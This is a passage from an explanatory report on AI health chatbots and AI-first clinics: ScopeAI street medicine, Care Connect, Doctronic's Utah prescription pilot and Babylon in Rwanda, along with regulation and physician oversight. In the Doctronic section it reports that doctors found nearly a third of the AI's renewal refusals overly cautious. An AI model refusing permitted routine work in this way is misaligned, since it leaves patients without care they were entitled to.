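Users then have to judge the answer. In KFF's May poll, 56 percent of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false. Graduates and people with incomes of $90,000 or more were more confident than others. Confidence is a poor measure of skill, and Bean's results suggest that many people overestimate their skill. But if richer users are better at rejecting bad advice, the same chatbot will help them more.

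Most of the evidence comes from tests in English. The ChatGPT Health test used English cases, and Mount Sinai, which led the test, lists non-English use among the subjects for future work in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. The Rwandan experiment is encouraging, since LLMs answered health workers nearly as well in Kinyarwanda as in English. The MIT experiment is less encouraging, since typing errors and slang made LLMs more likely to advise staying at home, and patients writing in a second language are likely to make such errors.

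It is harder to say how much a paid model helps. Free plans often use faster, cheaper models, and the comparison by Fraile Navarro and colleagues includes two pairs of models that roughly match the difference between free and paid plans. On patient-style questions with free-text answers, OpenAI's quick GPT-5.3 Instant was right 74 percent of the time and its slower GPT-5.4 was right 82 percent of the time. Google's quick Gemini 3 Flash was right 82 percent of the time and its larger Gemini 3.1 Pro 81 percent. When the models answered the original questions with a letter, the scores within each pair differed by at most one percentage point. Paying more may therefore improve the advice from one company's models but not another's, and patients have no easy way to find out.

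Access to medical records probably creates a larger inequality. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, adding vital signs, examination findings and test results raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 55 to 78 percent. Roughly 70 percent of the extra correct answers were for people who could safely have stayed at home. The added information reduced the share of these people whom the chatbot unnecessarily sent to a doctor from 95 to 34 percent. It made no significant difference for emergencies.

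A chatbot that works best with medical records works best for people who already have care. Someone who had a blood test last month can upload the results and get sound reassurance, but someone who hasn't seen a doctor for three years because they couldn't afford it will be told to see one. In KFF's first poll, 41 percent of people who used AI for health, or 13 percent of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information.

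### Evidence that it helps

People who use chatbots for health mostly like them. Of the users Pew surveyed, 47 percent found the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5 percent found it unhelpful. In the Gallup survey, 46 percent felt more confident talking to a provider and 22 percent thought AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, while 11 percent believed they had received unsafe advice. Patients can't always tell which advice was good, so these figures are better evidence of satisfaction than of effects on health.

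For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks while using LLMs during their medical care. The patients used the LLMs to decode medical terms, prepare for appointments, get emotional support and negotiate decisions with their clinicians. All of these uses help people who already have a clinician. The researchers had told participants that LLMs do not replace professional care.

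In one story from OpenAI, a woman in San Francisco typed her mother's symptoms into ChatGPT after the mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family had blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A reading confirmed the high blood pressure, and the mother went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026) describes a family that had spent 31 years without a clear diagnosis. A service that uses OpenAI's models to take symptom histories connected them with a specialist, who confirmed a rare genetic disease in less than a month.

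Such cases show that a chatbot can find what others have missed, but not how often it does. When 40 million people a day ask about health, a one-in-a-million event will happen 40 times a day. The company also has an incentive to collect these successes but not the cases in which its chatbot falsely reassured someone.

OpenAI also cites a larger study of a chatbot for people eligible for PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV infection. The study covered over 155,000 adults, and 80 percent of the chatbot's users came from racial and ethnic minorities. People who engaged with the chatbot started PrEP at three times the rate of those who didn't, and they kept 66 percent of their appointments, compared with 54 percent. People who choose to chat about HIV prevention are presumably already more interested in it, so much of the difference may have existed without the chatbot. The chatbot also reminded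 people of appointments with real clinicians, so the study is weak evidence of what happens where there are no clinicians.

### A symptom of poor access, or better than nothing?

GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* which argues that patients' growing reliance on chatbots is more a sign of failing access to health care than of a preference for the technology. Compared with a doctor the patient can see when necessary, a chatbot is a poor substitute, and praising it may relieve the pressure on governments and insurers to provide the doctor.

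The surveys only partly support this argument. Upper-income Americans use chatbots for health more than lower-income ones, and most users don't name cost or the lack of a provider as a major reason. The argument is much stronger for the poorest users. Wanting a quick answer can also reflect a lack of access, since a person who wants an answer tonight might have phoned a doctor if one had been available. In the Gallup survey, about four in ten recent users wanted help outside business hours, according to PBS.

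The counter-argument is that the chatbot should be compared with no advice at all. OpenAI concedes that AI will not reopen a closed hospital, but argues that it can help people where care is missing. Wachter similarly says that AI only has to do better than a system that already fails patients. This comparison seems fair for someone who has chest pain at two in the morning and no doctor.

But nearly everyone in rich countries can already look up medical advice with a search engine. In Bean's experiment, people who used their ordinary methods chose the right course of action as often as people with an LLM. Defenders of chatbots therefore have to show that chatbots help patients more than a web search does, and the models of 2024 did not. Today's models may well do so, but their advantage would have to hold when patients themselves describe their symptoms and interpret the answers.

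In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji compares chatbots with clinicians, who are trained to reach a diagnosis from an incomplete story. He concludes that patients should not currently use public LLMs for diagnosis or triage. That advice is sensible for patients who can phone a clinic in the morning, but it offers little to the 9 in 100 lower-income adults who ask a chatbot because they can't pay for a visit.

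Each of the three comparisons can be correct for some patients, and the one that applies to a given patient can change. Someone who uses a chatbot because the clinic is closed benefits if it tells them to go in the morning, but is worse off if it persuades them not to go. To find out which happens more often, researchers could randomly assign adults without a regular doctor to use either a current chatbot or web search, half to each, and count how many serious illnesses clinicians had found and treated in each group after a year.

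## Clinics where AI takes over part of the doctor's work

Some clinics now use AI for most of the consultation and have a doctor approve the result. Critics say health systems are giving this kind of care to poor people while everyone else still sees a doctor. The main services that work this way differ a good deal in whom they treat and in how much attention patients still get from a doctor.

| Service | Patients | What the doctor does | Who pays | Published results |
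|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeAI street medicine, California | Homeless people | Approves or changes the AI's plan, usually the same day | Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid | Company figures with no comparison group |
| Care Connect, Massachusetts | Insured people, many without a primary care doctor | Talks to the patient by video after an AI chat | Insurance and the hospital group | None for the service itself |
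| Doctronic, Utah | People who already have a prescription | Approves every renewal for now, a sample later | The patient, about $4 | How often company doctors agreed with the AI |
| Babylon, Rwanda (closed in 2023) | Anyone with a phone | Talks to the patient by phone, or leaves it to a nurse | Mostly public insurance | Numbers of users |

### ScopeAI on the street

Akido, a Los Angeles company that runs its own clinics, sends teams to treat people living in encampments, shelters and vineyards. LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier* describes a visit in which an outreach worker without medical training carries ScopeAI on a tablet. The software transcribes the conversation and suggests the next question, and once it has enough information it drafts diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. A doctor reads the draft remotely and approves it, changes it, or arranges to see the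 patient if the case is complex. In a demonstration with an imaginary 56-year-old woman who had trouble breathing, ScopeAI suggested chronic bronchitis or a related lung disease, a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler.

Most of these patients had little medical care to begin with. In a survey of homeless Californians by the University of California, San Francisco, only 39 percent had a primary care provider, and nearly a quarter had gone without medical care they needed in the past six months.

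Akido's street doctors each look after about 350 patients, up from about 200, according to Karthik Murali, who runs the company's safety-net programmes. He says they spend less time on routine questions and paperwork. If their hours haven't changed, the average patient gets 43 percent less of a doctor's time, though some of the lost time was spent on paperwork. But about 150 more people per doctor now have a doctor.

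Payment rules help to explain why the model reached poor patients first. Medi-Cal covers all of the street medicine programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area*. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that Medicaid lets Akido's doctors approve a plan without speaking to the patient, while many other insurers require a conversation first. Medicare, for example, pays for a telehealth visit only if patient and clinician talk in real time, except in federal demonstration projects in Alaska and Hawaii. Medicaid patients can therefore have less direct contact with a doctor than patients with many other insurers, even when the software is the same. The Medicaid rules have also made remote care easier to get, which was presumably their purpose.

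ScopeAI is now spreading to better-insured patients. In July 2026, Akido announced that it was extending the software across its roughly 100 clinics in California, New York City and Rhode Island, according to Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself ‘First AI-Native Health System’ in U.S*. Akido already had nearly that many clinics, so it was mainly expanding the use of the software. Akido works with commercial insurers and Medicare as well as Medicaid. Web Summit's *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI* describes next-day appointments and 45-minute visits in Akido's clinics, a doctor who reviews the draft plan in real time, and a fourfold increase in the number of patients a doctor can see each day. Each patient would then get a quarter of the doctor's time, so someone who used to get twenty minutes would get five, plus a much longer conversation with an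 assistant.

### What Akido's figures can show

MIT Technology Review reported that in Akido's tests on past cases, ScopeAI's top three suggestions included the correct diagnosis at least 92 percent of the time. By early 2026, the company was giving LAist a figure of 99 percent. Akido serves about 6,000 homeless people in Los Angeles. If each needed one diagnosis, ScopeAI's list would omit the correct one for 480 people at 92 percent and for 60 at 99 percent.

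Either rate might not hold in street outreach. In past cases, the "correct" diagnosis is normally the one a doctor recorded, so software that repeats the doctor's mistake is scored as correct. Past records also usually contain a history taken by a clinician, whereas an outreach worker has to get the history from someone who may be in withdrawal or afraid of doctors. When the software lists three diagnoses, the reviewing doctor still has to choose which one to treat.

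None of this shows whether patients get better. MIT Technology Review found that Akido had not compared ScopeAI visits with ordinary ones to see whether patients did at least as well. Akido reports that two-thirds of its homeless patients in Los Angeles see a provider on the day they enrol, 70 percent are still in the programme after six months, and emergency visits have fallen by 40 percent "in some areas". The last figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people often enrol during a crisis, when they use emergency departments most, and many would have used them less six months later anyway. The figure also covers only some areas, and results elsewhere may have been different.

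Akido is adding ScopeAI to its clinics over time, so it could run a proper comparison without much difficulty by choosing the order at random and comparing clinics that have the software with those still waiting. Hospital admissions and deaths would be better measures than the number of patients seen.

### The dispute over street medicine

Jared Goodner, Akido's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company wants to "pull the doctor out of the visit". In January 2026, Leah Goodridge, a tenants' rights lawyer, and Oni Blackstock, a physician, criticized that aim in the Guardian, writing that "we should not experiment on patients who are unhoused or have low incomes". Research on other medical AI gives their concern some support. A 2021 study in *Nature Medicine* found that software for reading chest X-rays missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients and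 in people on Medicaid.

Their objection would hold even if ScopeAI were accurate, because people with little choice of care can't easily refuse an experiment. A man living in a tent who dislikes the arrangement usually lacks an insured patient's option of looking for another doctor.

The strongest evidence for Akido concerns addiction, which Murali says affects eight in ten of its street patients. Some months before the Guardian article, one of its street-medicine doctors told MIT Technology Review that patients can now get treatment within 24 hours. Akido has since told Fierce Healthcare that it can start medication for opioid addiction within four hours of meeting a patient. These drugs substantially reduce deaths, and a person who agrees to treatment today may change their mind or overdose before a clinic has a free appointment.

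The AI may account for only part of the speed. Buprenorphine, one of the main drugs, is a controlled substance, and federal rules generally require a prescriber to speak to a new patient, at least by phone, before prescribing it remotely. If Akido's doctors do that, an outreach worker with a phone and a doctor on call might achieve much of the same speed without the AI, and Akido would have to do better than that to show what the AI adds.

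Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, doubts that the model suits homeless people. He told LAist about a patient with scabies, a skin infestation that doctors usually treat with a wash or cream. The patient had no shower, so Feldman prescribed tablets, with one dose to take immediately and another a week later. He had to decide whether to give him the second dose right away, though it might be lost or stolen, send him to a pharmacy for it, or try to find him again in a week. Feldman thinks that neither an AI nor a doctor who had never met the patient could make that decision well.

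Feldman's example is a good argument against the remote doctor, but a weaker one against the AI. An outreach worker standing beside the tent knows that there is no shower, and the software could be designed to prompt the worker for that information. His other worry is harder to solve through design, because a homeless patient who reacts badly to a drug has no easy way to reach the doctor who approved it.

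Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for a California Health Care Foundation investment fund, argues that if clinics for the poor stay out of AI, its benefits will go to wealthy communities. She also warns that software that works in Los Angeles may not work as well in the Bay Area.

### Care Connect and the privately insured

Poor people aren't the only ones health systems send to AI first. *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* (Bebinger, 2026) describes Tammy MacDonald, a woman in her late forties with private insurance whose primary care doctor died suddenly in August 2025. She needed blood pressure tablets and a follow-up after a breast cancer scare. She called ten practices near her home outside Boston. None was taking patients, though a few offered a visit in a year and a half or two years.

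Mass General Brigham, the largest hospital group in Massachusetts, sent one patient a link to a service called Care Connect. She typed answers to an AI agent for about ten minutes, and it sent a summary to a doctor, who saw her by video a day or two later. The AI also suggests a diagnosis and treatment plan to the doctor for each request. The service covers infections, rashes, sprains, mild to moderate mental health problems and chronic conditions such as diabetes. It sends patients who need tests to the group's own clinics and laboratories.

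Care Connect started with 12 doctors, who work remotely from around the United States. By December 2025, each was seeing 40 to 50 patients a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 10 to 12 minutes per patient, including time for notes. That is short by American standards, but MacDonald talked to a doctor about her treatment, and many of Akido's street patients do not.

At the time, 15,000 of the group's patients had no primary care doctor. The group planned to open the service in February 2026 to everyone in Massachusetts and New Hampshire with health insurance, leaving out the uninsured. Here AI went to people with more resources than Akido's patients, because even they could not find a doctor.

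Doctors at Mass General Brigham fear that Care Connect will slowly replace them. The group funds the service from the $400 million it has pledged to primary care over five years, and won't disclose how much the service costs. Michael Barnett, an internist in the group, called Care Connect "a band-aid for a broken system". Helen Ireland, who manages it, says that it is not replacing in-person care. Both could be right for now, but if the group's doctors keep leaving for rival networks and Care Connect takes on their patients, in-person care will shrink without anyone deciding to cut it.

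Steven Lin, head of primary care at Stanford's medical school, would limit the tool to urgent problems such as urinary infections. For people with several chronic illnesses, he thinks a human who sees them regularly is best. Still, he would rather patients got safe care through the tool than no care.

K Health, the company behind the software, paid for a study of its use in 461 online visits at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. The study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2025. Experts rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77 percent of visits and the doctors' in 67 percent. The AI was slightly better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines, while the doctors were better at adjusting as the conversation went on. The doctors could look at the AI's suggestions, but the researchers did not know whether they had. If many had not, the study is weak evidence of how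 well doctors supervise the tool. It also did not track patients' outcomes.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest towards letting AI work without a doctor. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions there for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but not controlled drugs or injections. The patient confirms their identity on a website, and the chatbot asks about their health and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026) reports that the chatbot then either renews the drug or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. Each renewal costs $4 during the pilot, according to the technology site techdatorom.

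Prescription renewals are a sensible first task to hand to AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors do this work unpaid, and that many prescriptions for chronic illness change little over the years. An AI renewal service helps patients whose doctor has retired, or who can't afford a visit just to keep taking the same tablets, much more than it helps patients whose doctor answers emails. But it only helps people who have seen a prescriber at some point.

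Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah has three phases. In the first, a clinician must authorize every request. In the second, the company will check 10 percent of cases, and in the third it will check cases at random. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91 percent of the time. When the doctor did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

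The 97 percent figure is generous, because a renewal passes if either doctor approves it. Per 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and the second would uphold about a third of those objections, leaving about 22 renewals that neither doctor would approve. If the company checked only a tenth of cases, it would look at about 2 of those 22, and the other 20 patients would get their tablets. Most of the disagreements so far have been minor, and some of the 22 patients may have needed only one more question. But the case for the second phase has to depend on how much harm those renewals would do, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

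The AI declined 28 percent of renewal requests. Doctors thought 31 percent of those refusals were overly cautious, or about 9 of every 100 requests. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company can tune the system to approve more. That would help patients who were refused for no good reason, but it would presumably also approve more doubtful renewals.

Doctronic's own doctors supplied all these judgements. The state has since started an independent review, removed one drug from the list and asked for better links to patients' usual records, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit yet. The office plans to collect data on how the service affects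 particular groups of patients, which could show whether it reaches poorer ones.

There was even less evidence before the launch. The company had a paper by its own scientists on 500 telehealth consultations. Its AI matched the doctors' diagnoses 80 percent of the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while techdatorom cites a 99.2 percent match with their treatment plans, apparently in the same 500 cases. Both figures can be true, because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment, but neither measures how well the AI handles prescription renewals.

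Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and in March 2026 eleven of its members asked the state to stop it. The state relied for oversight on a different board, which had five AI specialists and no doctors. Utah has since recruited clinical advisers and set up a joint working group with the licensing board.

A single 90-day renewal carries little risk for most people. The danger grows if repeated renewals replace the visit where the patient would have had a blood test. Several common blood pressure drugs can harm the kidneys or raise potassium, and the patient feels nothing until the problem is serious. Yesil (2026) similarly argues in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement with a reviewer measures whether the software followed the protocol and does not prove that patients avoid harm over time.

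In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots, covering refills for chronic illness, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and, for the first time, initial prescriptions, which are for acne. The acne service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Only about a quarter of dermatology offices in big US cities take Medicaid, so a cheap acne service could reach people who now get no care. However, a first prescription needs a diagnosis, whereas a renewal starts from one a clinician has already made.

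### Avatars, agents and public money

The proposals for rural America are more ambitious, but they are still plans, with no patient results to examine. Mehmet Oz, who runs the Medicare agency CMS, said in February 2026 that AI-based avatars were the best way to help some rural communities, NPR reported. In March, citing the shortage of rural doctors, he spoke of bringing AI agents to "every beneficiary" by the end of the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*.

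Supporters of avatars argue that patients would otherwise have nobody to see, which is true in some places. About half of US counties have no practising cardiologist. But an avatar can't listen to a heart, take blood or deliver a baby, so a county that gets one still needs a nurse, a laboratory and somewhere to send people. If the avatar makes it politically easier to close a clinic that provided these services, rural patients will be worse off.

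The federal health research agency, ARPA-H, also plans to award more than $50 million to developers of AI that can deliver heart care. One award of up to $9.2 million will go to a company called UpDoc for an autonomous agent that treats heart failure. The agent is intended for authorization by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). The authorization process should at least produce safety data before patients rely on the tool.

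The Philadelphia Inquirer's article also states that a new programme lets Medicaid pay for AI-powered wellness apps for the first time. This closely fits ACCESS, a CMS programme that pays for technology-supported care of chronic illness. But ACCESS covers people in traditional Medicare, so the article's reference to Medicaid may be a mistake. The difference matters here because Medicare covers older people at every income. ACCESS pays organisations according to results such as lower blood pressure and requires them to name a doctor as clinical director. Tying payment to results gives some protection against cheap software that does nothing, but it also rewards companies for enrolling the patients whose health is easiest to improve.

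### Babylon in Rwanda

An earlier attempt to spread doctors' attention through software ended badly. Babylon, a British company known for its symptom-checking chatbot, started a phone service in Rwanda in 2016. Patients dialled a short code on any mobile phone, and a nurse sorted the calls. A nurse or doctor then phoned back and texted the patient a code for a prescription or laboratory test. In 2020, Babylon signed a ten-year agreement with the government, and community health insurance covered consultations. More than two million people registered.

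The service relied mostly on human staff, and Babylon added an AI triage tool for its call-centre nurses only in late 2021. Rwanda therefore offers little evidence about AI itself and more about dependence on a supplier. The Rwandan service closed when its parent company collapsed in 2023, less than four years into the ten-year agreement. A patient in Boston could have gone back to a waiting list, but many Rwandans had only the nearest health centre, whose queues the service had been meant to shorten.

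Akido's street patients face a similar risk, because one company supplies the software, the outreach teams and the doctors. A public programme could reduce it by requiring that patients' records stay usable by another provider.

### What the rules require in late 2026

US state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, and no state licenses a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine. Utah can run its pilots because a 2024 state law lets officials waive rules for approved companies for one to three years. Texas and Wyoming also grant waivers, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Other countries have moved faster. In Argentina, the company Certuma worked with the medical regulator to offer prescriptions and advice through a chatbot.

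The FDA could in principle stop Doctronic, because it oversees software that directly affects treatment. It has signalled it does not plan to, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which the states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

For tools such as ScopeAI, the more important rule is an exemption in a 2016 federal law. Software that advises clinicians is exempt from FDA review if the clinician can independently check the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. The doctor's review therefore protects the patient and probably also keeps the software exempt. If doctors approve plans too quickly to check the reasoning, the grounds for the exemption disappear, but the law does not require anyone to measure how quickly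 they approve them.

California requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. Utah's agreement is stricter and requires Doctronic to tell every patient that they are dealing with AI.

It is unclear who is liable when the AI is wrong. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said that courts have not worked out whether the company behind an AI carries the same responsibility, mostly because the question has not come before them. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, which gives patients some protection, but those who can't afford a lawyer are less likely to collect on it.

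Many states limit how many physician assistants (clinicians with shorter training than doctors) one doctor may supervise, but there seems to be no comparable limit on how many AI-drafted plans a doctor may approve in a day.

### Does the sign-off catch errors?

Results from Utah's first phase are mildly reassuring. Doctors questioned 9 percent of the AI's recommendations, which suggests that they were not approving everything without reading. However, they knew that the state would see the results, and reviewers are likely to be most careful during a closely watched pilot that lasts only a few months.

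Experiments are less reassuring. In a 2025 simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to answer patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, a few of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions made even the most experienced radiologists much less accurate. They graded 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell further, from 80 to 20 percent.

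If ScopeAI's draft were wrong for 8 patients in 100 and the reviewing doctor caught a third of the errors, more than 5 patients in 100 would still get the wrong plan. If the draft were wrong for 1 in 100 and the doctor caught the same share, fewer than 1 would. The accuracy of the draft therefore matters more than the doctor's sign-off, and Akido has tested the draft only on past cases. These rates come from a different task, so this is only an illustration.

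A remote reviewer also has less information than a doctor who examines the patient. In the Nigerian trial, the doctors who read only the notes found far fewer errors. Akido's reviewers are in a similar position, though a full transcript gives them more detail than a health worker's short summary would.

Companies could show how well their doctors check the AI's plans without running a large trial. Their software can record how long a doctor keeps each plan open and how often doctors change the plans. They could also add a few plans with known errors each week and publish the share that doctors catch, or have a doctor examine a random sample of patients in person. Akido has set up an outside panel of clinicians, insurers and patient advocates to oversee its AI, which would be well placed to ask for these figures. Medi-Cal, which pays for the street programme, could make them a condition of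 payment.

### What people who pay for a doctor get

The claim that the poor get AI in place of doctors also depends on what the rich get, and evidence about that is mostly anecdotal. Concierge practices sell time with a doctor, so they have little reason to use AI to shorten visits. They have more reason to use it for notes, record review and second opinions, which it can do without replacing the doctor. Amazon's One Medical, a chain whose members pay a yearly fee, introduced an AI assistant in January 2026 that answers members' questions using their records and can book visits with a clinician. The paid AI mammogram programme in the US likewise adds a specialist's opinion in some cases.

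Forward tried to sell AI in place of doctors to people with money. It charged $149 a month for high-tech primary care, and in late 2023 it launched CarePods, booths in which customers tested themselves with AI guidance for $99 a month. The company closed a year later. One failure proves little, but too few people with other options chose the booths to keep them open, and Akido's street patients don't have those options.

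The number of patients per doctor is a poor guide to who gets more attention. An Akido street doctor has fewer patients (350) than a typical concierge doctor (just under 600), but the street doctor's homeless patients are far sicker and hard to find, and concierge patients see their doctor in person. A fairer comparison would count the minutes a doctor spends talking to each patient in a year, by type of insurance. Akido treats people on Medicaid, Medicare and commercial plans with the same software, so it probably has the data to make that comparison within a single company.
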